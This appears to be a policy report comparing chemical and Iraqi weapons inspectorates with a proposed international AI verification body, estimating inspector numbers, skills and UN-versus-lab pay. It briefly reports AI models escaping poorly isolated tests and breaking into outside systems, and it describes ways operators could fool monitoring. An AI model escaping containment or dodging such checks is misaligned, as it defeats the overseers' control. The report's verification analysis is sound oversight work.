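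With the shorter course, the OPCW also postponed detailed training for inspections that follow an accusation and for investigations of chemical attacks, along with much of the hands-on practice. New inspectors were to learn the rest by working on teams with highly experienced colleagues, much as the IAEA's early recruits had learned on the job. The OPCW had no such colleagues in 1997, so it could not have used the seven-week course for its first class. The tenure limit would also gradually remove the experienced inspectors this approach depended on. Most of the inspectors who taught Group C had joined in 1997 and 1998 and were approaching the end of their service.

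## UNMOVIC from 2000 to 2003: a trained roster waiting for access

UNMOVIC faced more uncertainty than the OPCW's founders, who had to plan their first course without knowing when the treaty would take effect. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors for almost three years, so the organization did not know whether they would ever work. It hired a small headquarters staff and trained a roster of outside experts, who numbered 230 by the spring of 2002. When Iraq agreed to admit inspectors that autumn, UNMOVIC took about as long to start inspecting as UNSCOM had in 1991, but it could then visit far more sites.

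### New rules for inspectors

After allegations that American agencies had used UNSCOM to spy, the Security Council changed whom inspectors worked for. UNMOVIC's organizational plan of April 2000 repeats the requirement in the Council's resolution that inspectors be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. The plan also repeats the requirement that they come from "the broadest possible geographical base", though the head of UNMOVIC could recruit from other arms-control organizations if he thought it necessary.

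Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997, took charge of UNMOVIC on 1 March 2000. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, he planned to pay inspectors from UN funds so that governments could not give them orders. UNMOVIC could afford this because it inherited the 0.8 per cent share of Iraq's oil revenue that UNSCOM had received in its later years. It still borrowed a few specialists, mainly medical and communications staff.

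Blix also restricted contact with intelligence services. Only he and one office could receive secret information from governments. The office's staff could ask questions and explain what UNMOVIC needed, but they could not pass intelligence back. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the last chapter of the history UNMOVIC published in 2007, acknowledges that this rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing what they knew. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment, which gave governments fewer chances to hide listening devices in it.

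### A small staff and a roster

Hiring complete teams in 2000 would have meant paying people to wait for Iraq to admit inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, Blix proposed to hire a small core immediately and add the inspection teams once operations began. UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) repeats his reason that full recruitment might not be "practical or prudent" until Iraq accepted the resolution. The roster let him train inspectors early, and UNMOVIC would give them short-term UN contracts when it needed them.

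Blix wrote to every UN member state on 13 March 2000 to ask for candidates, a month before the Council approved his plan, according to UNMOVIC's *First quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). Many people also applied on their own. The first course began on 11 July, 207 days after the resolution and 132 days after Blix took office. In those 132 days he planned the organization and found and interviewed candidates.

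UNMOVIC's quarterly reports and its later history give these figures:

| Date | Core professional staff | People on the roster | Basic courses completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2000 | 42 | not given | 1 |
| End of November 2000 | 43 | 23 | 1, with a second under way |
| End of August 2001 | not given | 178 | 4 |
| End of November 2001 | 46 | 180 | 4 |
| End of May 2002 | 58 | 230 | 5 |
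| End of February 2003 | 75 | not given | at least 6 |

The first course had 44 participants, according to UNMOVIC's *Second quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000), but the roster had only 23 members three months later. Most of the others were probably headquarters staff. Later courses mainly trained people for the roster. The second course had 58 participants, 49 of whom were expected to join the roster, according to UNMOVIC's *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). Blix was not sure he would find enough candidates for a third course, so he wrote to governments again that November. The third and fourth courses together added about 106 people. The fourth, in Canada, had 59 participants from 24 countries, according to UNMOVIC's *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001).

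In UNMOVIC's *Ninth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002), Blix counted some 230 people on the roster, all of whom had completed basic training. More than 80 of them had gone on to specialized courses. A press summary by StrategyPage, a military news site, gives the right staff and roster figures for mid-2002 but misreads the training figures, claiming that only 80 people had taken the month-long course.

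UN officials estimated in December 2000 that UNMOVIC had between a third and a half of the inspectors it would need, according to *UN*, a report by the Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba. If they were counting the 72 people Blix expected on the roster that month, UNMOVIC needed about 145 to 215 inspectors in total. The roster reached that range by the summer of 2001, about 18 months after the resolution.

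Most of its members were also still available in March 2006, three years after the last inspection. UNMOVIC had by then trained 381 people, of whom 30 were working at headquarters, and more than 300 of the other 351 had confirmed that they would still serve. UNMOVIC kept in touch with them through a newsletter and further courses, which cost much less than salaries. But their agreement to serve did not guarantee that they were ready, since even those who had inspected Iraq had not done so for three years.

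### Five weeks of training and a mock inspection

While inspectors were at work in Baghdad, Time magazine reported that UNMOVIC had filled 302 places and rejected hundreds of applications, some from what its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, called "adventurers". The successful applicants were 25 to 65 years old and included military officers, chemists, bacteriologists and photo interpreters. They had to speak English and work well in a team. They earned about $70,000 to $80,000 a year tax free, somewhat more than the OPCW had paid its P-4 inspectors in 1997.

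Everyone, including the headquarters staff, took the basic course. UNMOVIC called it month-long and Time says it lasted five weeks, which is consistent. The fifth course, for example, opened on 18 February 2002, according to UNMOVIC's chronology, and ended on 22 March, so it lasted five working weeks.

Trainees first heard lectures on UNSCOM's work, the Security Council's resolutions, their own rights and Iraq's obligations. They studied Iraq's banned weapons and the civilian equipment that could help make them, and learned to work safely around chemicals and munitions. The resolution also required cultural training. In the first course, academics from Columbia University taught Iraq's history, economy, politics and society.

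The trainees then specialized in chemical weapons, biological weapons, missiles or import monitoring. They learned to use detection equipment and to notice when something looked wrong in a factory that could serve both civilian and military purposes. In mock inspections, people playing Iraqi officials hid fake missiles or fake mustard gas from them. UNSCOM's early inspectors had not met such obstruction until they were in Iraq.

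UNMOVIC's five-week course was a quarter as long as the OPCW's first course. UNMOVIC could manage with less training partly because its inspectors would work in only one country, under one set of rules, and because it chose people who already had a speciality. Like the OPCW, it depended on governments for places to train. The United States and France provided staff and sites for the first two courses, and the lecturers charged no fee.

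From April 2001 UNMOVIC added advanced courses. About 20 people took an 11-day course on biological weapons in November 2001, and missile experts had their own course in May 2002. UNMOVIC also began to train headquarters staff as chief inspectors, who would lead teams in the field.

### From Iraq's consent to the first inspections

Iraq announced on 16 September 2002 that it would readmit inspectors. Two weeks later Blix and the head of the IAEA met an Iraqi delegation in Vienna to settle practical arrangements. In *The UNMOVIC Mission*, a lecture to the sixth training course on 7 October, Blix (2002) told the trainees that he wanted the arrangements clear before he sent anyone. The Security Council then negotiated stronger powers for the inspectors and approved them on 8 November. Inspections resumed on 27 November, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman*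 (2003).

UNMOVIC's first inspections came 72 days after Iraq's consent. In 1991 UNSCOM started with no inspectors, yet it began its first inspection 64 days after Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms. UNMOVIC's roster therefore did not produce an earlier first inspection. Diplomacy took up most of the time in 2002, and inspections began only 19 days after the Council's vote.

Training people in advance made more difference to the scale of the work. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before, averaging more than six inspections a day, seven days a week. At three to six sites each, the 19 UNSCOM and IAEA missions between May and mid-October 1991 would have covered roughly 60 to 115 sites. The comparison is rough because the 1991 teams often spent longer at heavily bombed weapons plants, but that alone can't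 explain such a large difference.

UNMOVIC had more than 200 people in Iraq at the end of February 2003, including support staff, the highest figure it reported. Most inspectors expected to stay one to four months. Such short tours would eventually have exhausted the roster. If UNMOVIC needed 100 inspectors in Iraq at a time and each served for three months, 230 people would have covered about seven months before anyone had to serve a second tour. UNMOVIC withdrew after less than four months, just before the American-led invasion.

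### What the inspectors thought worked and failed

UNMOVIC's staff wrote the lessons-learned chapter, so they were judging their own organization. But they were frank about its faults, many of which involved personnel.

They counted training as one of three main improvements on UNSCOM, along with a separate analysis division and teams that mixed specialities. The roster was "a real asset" because UNMOVIC could look for particular skills before it needed them. Potential team members had also worked together before entering Iraq. The wide range of nationalities made it hard for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. Women on the teams could search private homes and women-only areas at some sites.

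The most serious staffing problem was a shortage of leaders. UNSCOM's small headquarters staff had both planned inspections and analysed the results, which left little time for analysis. UNMOVIC gave the two jobs to separate divisions and planned to rotate experts between them. But it allowed only headquarters staff to be chief inspectors, and Blix also needed experienced people in New York to write reports for the Security Council. The inspectors called the result a "tug of war" between the two divisions. The roster supplied plenty of team members, but they needed field experience before they could lead.

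Although its roster included experts from more than 40 countries, UNMOVIC, like UNSCOM, struggled to find chemical process engineers, missile engineers, munitions specialists and people who understood fermenters, the tanks in which factories grow bacteria. Interpreters were even scarcer because they needed to know both Iraqi Arabic and the technical vocabulary. When a second translator checked a translation, its meaning often changed.

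The inspectors also had trouble with photography and interviewing, which seemed to need no specialist. UNSCOM's early teams included professional photographers, but both organizations later left the job to inspectors with little training, and some pictures were too blurred or badly labelled to use. In interviews, inspectors often asked vague questions, hoping for a revealing answer, and their notes of the same conversation could differ widely. The chapter recommends professional photographers for important missions and a written plan for each interview that sets out who will ask what.

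It also advises against choosing chief inspectors mainly for their academic or technical record. Some chief inspectors had led monitoring teams for 90 to 100 days without a break, in great heat and among hostile officials. Their ability to manage people largely determined whether the mission succeeded.

A later article from the Arms Control Association called UNMOVIC "demonstrably capable" and argued that the UN should preserve the commission's skills in a permanent inspection body.

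### Experience against independence

Critics feared that the new rules would keep out the people who knew Iraq's weapons best. While UNMOVIC was recruiting its first staff, the Washington Institute reported that some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by excluding experienced arms-control professionals, and that Blix was resisting them. The institute did not name those members or anyone UNMOVIC had turned away.

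The resolution did not bar UNSCOM's inspectors from joining UNMOVIC, which estimated that it kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. If this means a third of the 60 or so people at UNSCOM's headquarters in 1998, about 20 stayed. One was Nikita Smidovich, who had led missile inspections for UNSCOM and went on to run UNMOVIC's training. In November 2001, however, Blix described his headquarters staff as "largely new".

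Even without political pressure, the contracts may have deterred some veterans, because those who joined UNMOVIC's headquarters had to leave their employers, unlike UNSCOM's borrowed experts. The roster made this less of an obstacle for people willing to serve for only a few months.

UNMOVIC also had less experience to lose than UNSCOM's long history suggests. Most of UNSCOM's inspectors had taken part in only one or two missions, and governments had sent less experienced people over time. A small group who had gone back repeatedly held the valuable knowledge. Losing two-thirds of that group would have hurt UNMOVIC, and there are signs that it did. UNMOVIC later admitted that both its staff and its courses needed more weapons expertise, so that inspectors could distinguish the remains of old banned weapons from the ordinary munitions scattered across Iraq.

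In return, UNMOVIC gained inspectors whose salaries and careers did not depend on a lending government. But they were not independent of the Security Council, and the Washington Institute thought the resolution gave the Council much more control over UNMOVIC than it had had over UNSCOM. An incident in August 2000 supports this view. According to the Arms Control Association's *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report*, UNMOVIC changed the wording of a report on its readiness to start work. Its advisory commissioners apparently feared the original wording would force a divided Council to return to the subject of Iraq too soon.

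UNMOVIC's results do not settle the argument. Iraq gave inspectors better access in 2002 than it often had in the 1990s, but American forces were gathering nearby, and the threat of war probably mattered more than who paid the inspectors. The results also do not show whether more veterans would have found more weapons, because after the invasion American investigators found no stockpiles that UNMOVIC had missed.

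On balance, the case for independence is stronger. Another spying scandal could have ended the inspections, while training and time in the field could replace some of the lost experience. But that training depended on UNMOVIC keeping some veterans to teach, so the argument would not have justified excluding all of them.

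## The work AI inspectors would do and how many would be needed

No international AI inspectorate was known to exist in late 2026, but several groups were asking for something like one. In July, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported on a new international body, though it is unclear whether it will have inspectors. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes an October letter in which about 400 scientists asked for a body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents.

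In November Canada joined a voluntary declaration in which ten AI companies promised to allow some independent testing. The United States and China had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, said such promises never work if there are "no people to do the follow-ups".

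Job descriptions for AI inspectors have to come from researchers' proposals. Most proposals start with AI chips, the specialized processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run large models. Chips are physical objects that inspectors could follow, and there would be few factories to watch. The United Nations estimates in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

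According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must check that a country uses its declared chips as it claims and that it has no undeclared chips doing something else. The evidence could come from security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Engineers have yet to build or fully test many of these devices, so an early agreement would depend heavily on people.

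### Counting chips and checking serial numbers

The simplest inspection resembles a stock audit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that governments declare their data centres and register the chips in them. Inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the register and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start within a year if governments gave inspectors access.

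*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Each country would submit a register of its chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, listing their location, type, number and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could also watch owners move chips or destroy broken ones.

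On site, an inspector would choose servers at random, watch a technician open them, read the serial numbers and look for broken seals. Data-centre technicians and stock auditors already do similar work.

A sampling formula in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper from an American think tank, shows how many chips they would have to check:

Sample size = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − m)

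If 1 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, inspectors need to check about 230 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. That number is about the same for a site with 100,000 chips as for one with a million. CNAS allowed less than ten minutes per chip. At ten minutes each, 230 chips would take 38 hours, or about two and a half days for two pairs of inspectors. The CNAS figure was for chips that owners sent in by post, so opening servers that are in use could take longer.

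The formula works only if serial numbers are hard to forge and the operator cannot borrow chips from another site before the inspectors arrive. It also cannot reveal a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but think sites with the equivalent of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

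### Inspecting power and networks

An electrical engineer can examine a building's transformers, cooling equipment and backup generators to estimate how many chips it could run. If the building can support far more chips than its owner has declared, the inspectors should ask why.

Inspectors can tell from the network what the chips could do together. To train a large model, thousands of chips must exchange data very quickly. Running a finished model for users (inference) takes dozens or a few hundred closely connected chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together.

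Inspectors would trace cables, check the network equipment, and place seals and cameras so that nobody could add a faster link unnoticed. Network engineers already have these skills, and they would not need to see any of the operator's code. Someone with recent experience of training large models would have to set the limit on link speed and revise it, because better methods of training across distant sites could make the limit useless. The limit might also be too strict for permitted services that handle images or video.

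Monitoring only large data centres also gives cheats a reason to spread their work over many small ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter version of Scher and Thiergart's paper, favours chips that can run models but not train them. Such chips would reduce the need for this kind of inspection, but manufacturers would first have to make them.

### Testing hardware for tampering

Checking a seal, a casing or an identity code takes little training. It is much harder to discover whether a chip contains a hidden circuit, or whether someone has copied the secret key that proves the chip's identity. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips, including the H100, could withstand an attack by a capable state.

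Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of a chip's physical layout with the code that describes its design among the unsolved problems. Chip manufacturers' failure analysts, academic hardware-security researchers and some intelligence agencies have relevant skills. These specialists would work mostly in a laboratory. Field inspectors would select each sample, seal it and record everyone who handled it, so a few specialists could serve a large corps of inspectors.

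### Checking what computation was run

The most direct method is to read the code. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve each run between those limits in writing after checking that the code used only permitted techniques. Neither inspector could take away data or storage devices.

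Scher and Thiergart describe methods that reveal less to the inspector:

- An inspector reads the code once and records the chips' power use and network traffic while it runs. Later inspectors only check that the readings still match.
- The operator keeps a detailed record of a training run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust.
- Inspectors add up all the work they have confirmed and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time, to see whether enough capacity remains for a violation.

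Adding up the chips' work requires a lot of judgment. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations could be innocent, because engineers often repeat calculations to save memory, or they could come from a hidden second training run. An inspector who has recently trained large models would know how much repetition is normal. A general software auditor could follow the arithmetic but might accept a false explanation.

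### Evaluating models

A model inspector first has to confirm that the developer has supplied the same model it is training or selling, by comparing the code and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. The inspector then tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, in a protected computing environment that keeps the model secret from the inspector and the tests secret from the developer.

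Technicians could learn to run a fixed set of tests, but specialists are needed to decide what to test and to judge whether a model has shown its full ability. Scher and Thiergart consider the methods for keeping basic tests secure nearly solved in theory, whereas the science of evaluation is still young. Government AI security institutes, frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) and private evaluation firms employ such specialists, few of whom can work independently of the developers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies choose.

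The tests would also go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, but AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). An AI inspection corps would therefore need specialists to keep rewriting its procedures, even in years when it inspected few models.

### Auditing records and interviewing staff

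Records can reveal false declarations that inspectors would miss on a tour of the building. Auditors would compare purchase orders, shipping papers, electricity bills and maintenance logs with the chip register. Forensic accountants and customs investigators know how to do this, but they would need a machine-learning engineer's help to tell whether the logs of a training run looked complete.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) suggests that exporters check company filings to see who really owns a buyer and whether its declared use of the chips fits its business. An inspectorate could use the same checks to choose which sites to visit.

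Interviewers would ask technicians and researchers separately about the same events and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but how well they work would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how well they lied. Police investigators and former arms inspectors have the right experience. Technical experts would need training in interviewing, which UNMOVIC's inspectors often did badly.

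### Which skills are scarce

Nobody has trained an AI inspectorate, so the division below is a judgment based on the tasks and on earlier inspectorates. A short course like UNMOVIC's might be enough for a data-centre engineer, but it could not give an accountant the experience of training a frontier model.

| Task | What experienced professionals could learn in weeks | What needs a scarce specialist |
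|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sampling, reading serial numbers, checking seals | Recognizing sophisticated forgeries |
| Power and networks | Measuring capacity, tracing cables, installing sensors | Setting limits that prevent large training runs |
| Hardware tampering | Choosing and sealing samples | Finding hidden circuits and stolen keys |
| Computation | Reading meters, comparing logs with the register | Judging code, efficiency and unexplained work |
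| Models | Running fixed tests | Designing tests and bringing out hidden abilities |
| Records | Checking purchases, transfers and electricity bills | Judging records of training runs |
| Interviews | Planning questions and comparing answers | Following up technical answers |

Specialists do not need to attend every visit. For example, a specialist could write the procedure for checking network speeds, and technicians could apply it at a hundred sites. This works less well for inspecting code and models, because each case may be different.

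### What instruments and AI tools could take over

Machines could do much of the routine monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of AI chips as the first line of verification, with inspectors visiting when something looks wrong. In a database of 33 arms-control treaties, they found that organizations with their own inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

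Cameras can watch doors, seals can show that someone has opened a server, and meters can record power use continuously. Chips could also help verify their own locations. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and measures the delay before it answers, which limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar considers this method relatively cheap, but it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. She thinks video inspections are easier to fake than visits, partly because AI can now generate convincing footage.

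A more ambitious device would enclose each chip or server in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors its work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a version that confirms a chip's location, and another year to produce it and fit it to existing chips.

Each side would have to trust that the other had not built a secret way into these devices. Reports of listening devices in UNSCOM's equipment would make suspicion reasonable. Sensors can also mislead without tampering. Scher and Thiergart note that an operator might disguise training as ordinary use of a model by making it about 20 per cent slower, a slowdown that a determined government could accept.

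AI tools could compare thousands of log entries, search code for banned techniques and point out contradictions between interviews. They might even inspect a secret model and report only whether it complied with the rules, although Scher and Thiergart say this would require favourable advances in AI. The inspected party could fear that the tool's maker had trained it to copy secrets, while the inspecting party could fear that the other side knew how to deceive it. Operators would also have reason to keep such tools off their networks, because AI models had escaped from poorly isolated tests and broken into outside systems before the scientists wrote their October letter.

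For the first few years, instruments would probably save more time for guards and technicians than for specialists. People would also have to install, repair and test the instruments.

### Estimates for two agreements

A 2023 CNAS paper contains one of the few published staffing estimates. It proposed that the US Commerce Department check exported AI chips with three people at headquarters and one in each of 30 offices abroad. It estimated that these 33 people could check up to 30,000 chips a year for about $11 million, including $9.9 million to employ them.

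Few inspectors would be needed because they would hardly travel. Owners would mail their chips to the nearest office instead. Mailing a chip proves that the owner still has it and can deliver it in time, but not which building it came from or what it was used for there, so rival governments would probably want inspectors to visit sites too.

An estimate for visits depends on the number of large AI data centres, which nobody has agreed on because there is no agreed definition of "large". Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres of all kinds, of which only a small fraction probably hold AI chips. Weijers, Veld and Baker list 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, but this is not a count of large AI clusters. The estimates below therefore assume 100, 200 or 500 sites.

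They use the staffing formula from the first section and these further assumptions:

- A visit to count chips takes four inspectors six days each, including travel and the report, and an inspector can work 100 such days a year.
- Inspectors also cover 20 chip factories. Scher and Thiergart put the number that make the most advanced chips at fewer than 20. In the high case one inspector is always on duty at each factory, which takes five people.
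- Each hardware laboratory has ten specialists.
- Some sites have two resident inspectors, as American nuclear power plants do, with one extra person for every four residents to cover leave and training.
- Two specialists spend five days each, including travel, on every training run they review.
- Evaluating one model takes a year of one person's work, for example four people for about ten weeks.
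- One pair of interviewers serves 20 sites.

| Work | Low / middle / high assumption | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at data centres | 100 / 200 / 500 sites, with 2 / 3 / 4 visits a year | 48 / 144 / 480 |
| Watching chip factories | Quarterly visits / monthly visits / constant presence | 19 / 58 / 100 |
| Testing hardware | 1 / 2 / 4 laboratories | 10 / 20 / 40 |
| **Total for an agreement limited to counting chips** | | **77 / 222 / 620** |
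| Resident inspectors | At 50 / 200 / 500 sites | 125 / 500 / 1,250 |
| Reviewing training runs | 200 / 1,000 / 5,000 a year | 20 / 100 / 500 |
| Evaluating models | 10 / 30 / 100 a year | 10 / 30 / 100 |
| Interviewing staff | 100 / 200 / 500 sites | 10 / 20 / 50 |
| **Total for an agreement that also checks workloads and models** | | **242 / 872 / 2,520** |

Counting chips would take about 80 to 620 inspectors, and checking workloads and models as well would take about 240 to 2,500. The ranges are wide because the number of sites, the number of training runs and the amount of permanent presence are all guesses. The middle column gives reasonable planning figures if governments limit inspections to the largest sites, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends doing to protect trade secrets.

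The chip-counting estimate looks plausible when compared with existing inspectorates. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, or between two and three per facility. The middle case assumes three visits per site. Each visiting inspector does the equivalent of about four complete inspections a year, which is close to the IAEA's ratio of inspections to inspectors in 1970. At the IAEA's 1986 ratio of almost 11, the same 600 visits would need only 56 inspectors instead of 144. The OPCW now has about 100 inspectors in all.

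Support staff would more than double the payroll. If an AI body had as many other staff per inspector as the IAEA's safeguards department had in 1986, it would have about 510 employees in the middle case for counting chips and about 2,000 in the middle case for the wider agreement. At CNAS's figure of $300,000 per employee, they would cost about $150 million and $600 million a year. These sums exclude most equipment and any extra pay for scarce specialists.

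Resident inspectors are the largest group in the wider agreement. Two residents working normal hours cannot watch a site at night, and keeping one person on duty at all times would raise the middle case from 500 residents to 1,000. Governments have sometimes accepted a heavier presence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that 30 American inspectors lived beside a single Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. Most residents would be engineers and technicians, whom the corps could train quickly. Trusted sensors could replace many of them.

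The number of code reviewers needed depends on where the agreement sets its threshold for training runs that require approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week. One such cluster could therefore generate about 50 approval requests a year. If 1,000 clusters did so, the corps would need 5,000 reviewers to handle the 50,000 requests, on the assumptions above. Few clusters would train new models every week, and the draft treaty allows faster approval for activities such as medical AI, but a low threshold could still overwhelm any corps. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but it would also risk missing dangerous training as methods become more efficient.

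The corps could not train hardware specialists, code reviewers and model evaluators in weeks, as it could other inspectors. The wider agreement would need 40 of these specialists in the low case, 150 in the middle case and 640 in the high case. Half as many would be enough if each could supervise one capable but less experienced engineer. Scher and Thiergart think only hundreds to thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI development or to the design and manufacture of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues later estimated that thousands or tens of thousands could do the AI research that their treaty would restrict. From a pool of 5,000, the middle case would take 3 per cent and the high case 13 per cent.

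## Whether an AI verification body could hire against frontier labs

A body that checked workloads and models as well as chips would need about 150 scarce specialists, on the middle estimate in the previous section. These are hardware-security engineers, model evaluators, and people who can review training code. Frontier labs also want these specialists and pay much more than the UN, mainly because they give their staff shares. The difference in salary alone is smaller than it looks, because UN staff pay no income tax. UN pay is also higher after tax than what the British government offers for similar work, and that government has hired people from the leading labs.

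Counting chips would require only about 20 of these specialists, and a new body could probably hire them on ordinary UN terms. Hiring 150 would probably require special pay and short contracts. The high estimate of 640 looks unrealistic for a new organization.

### UN pay in 2026

UN bodies add post adjustment to the base salary at a percentage that depends on the city:

Tax-free pay = net base salary × (1 + post adjustment percentage ÷ 100)

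The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) regulates both parts. The ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* starts a P-5 at $103,165 in 2026. Its *Consolidated Post Adjustment Circular* (2026) sets the post adjustment for Vienna at 56.3%, which brings the total to about $161,000. The table applies the same calculation to the first and last regular steps of each grade.

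| Grade | Vienna | The Hague | New York | Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-3 | $111,000–144,000 | $108,000–139,000 | $125,000–162,000 | $138,000–179,000 |
| P-4 | $134,000–170,000 | $130,000–164,000 | $151,000–190,000 | $167,000–210,000 |
| P-5 | $161,000–198,000 | $156,000–191,000 | $181,000–222,000 | $200,000–245,000 |

Geneva's higher figures mostly compensate for higher prices, so putting the headquarters there would not make the job much more attractive.

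Recent IAEA notices come close to these totals. *Senior Inspector(P5)* offers about $157,000 to start, and *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* about $107,000. Both contracts last 36 months. Inspectors also receive a rental subsidy, a grant for their children's education and six weeks' annual leave, but they pay pension and health insurance contributions out of their salaries.

The tax exemption is a large part of the offer, but the United States taxes its citizens on their UN salaries. A new body would have to refund the tax to its American staff, as UN organizations generally do.

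### Salaries at the labs

Four job notices give an idea of what the labs pay for the skills an inspectorate would need. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* would build and test autonomous AI systems and develop defences against them. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* would train and evaluate models so that AI agents do less harm.

The other two OpenAI jobs are in hardware security. OpenAI asks for at least ten years' experience for its *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, as the OPCW did for its P-4 chemical engineers in 1997. OpenAI has also advertised for a software engineer to work on the security of its own hardware. All three jobs come with shares as well as the salaries below.

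| Job | Annual salary | Salary ÷ starting P-5 pay in Vienna | The same after 40 per cent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, red-team engineer | $320,000–850,000 | 2.0–5.3 | 1.2–3.2 |
| OpenAI, agent-safety researcher | $380,000–500,000 | 2.4–3.1 | 1.4–1.9 |
| OpenAI, hardware security architect | $293,000–490,000 | 1.8–3.0 | 1.1–1.8 |
| OpenAI, hardware security engineer | $230,000–385,000 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.9–1.4 |

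The 40 per cent rate is an assumption for a high earner in California. The real rate would be lower for somebody earning $230,000 and higher for somebody earning $850,000. If the body hired a specialist at P-4 instead of P-5, every ratio would rise by about a fifth.

Higher prices in San Francisco narrow the difference again. The ICSC's pay index is 179.7 for San Francisco and 156.3 for Vienna, which implies that a salary buys about 13 per cent less in San Francisco. Adjusted for this, the lowest salary for the agent-safety researcher is worth about 1.2 times a starting P-5's pay instead of 1.4.

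On salary alone, an engineer near the bottom of the labs' ranges could move to Vienna without losing much, while one near the top would give up between a third and two-thirds of their salary. The labs also pay in shares, which for many employees are worth more than the salary.

### Shares and the cost of leaving

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Quartz traces the average to financial projections for 2025 that OpenAI shared with investors. The total is about $6 billion a year, ten times the estimated annual cost of the whole AI inspectorate in the wider agreement's middle case.

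If the agent-safety researcher earned $440,000, the middle of the range, and received the average amount of stock, they would make $1.94 million before tax. After 40 per cent tax, that is about seven times a starting P-5's pay in Vienna. The salary alone, after the same tax, would be 1.6 times the P-5's pay.

Seven is probably too high for a typical evaluator, because an average includes executives and star researchers with very large awards. Founders' fortunes are an even worse guide, because an inspectorate does not need to hire founders. Each of Anthropic's seven founders plans to sell about $250 million of shares when the company goes public, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

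Anthropic's filings show more clearly what keeps ordinary employees in place. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. It pays many employees in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that they earn by staying. Most of these units take four years to earn in full, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

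At the end of June, Anthropic expected to record another $23.7 billion in expenses for these units as their holders earned them. Divided among the 5,300 people it employed three months later, that is about $4.5 million each. The real average is uncertain because contractors can also hold units and the company kept hiring over the summer. But a typical employee who resigned would probably give up far more than the UN could pay over a three-year contract.

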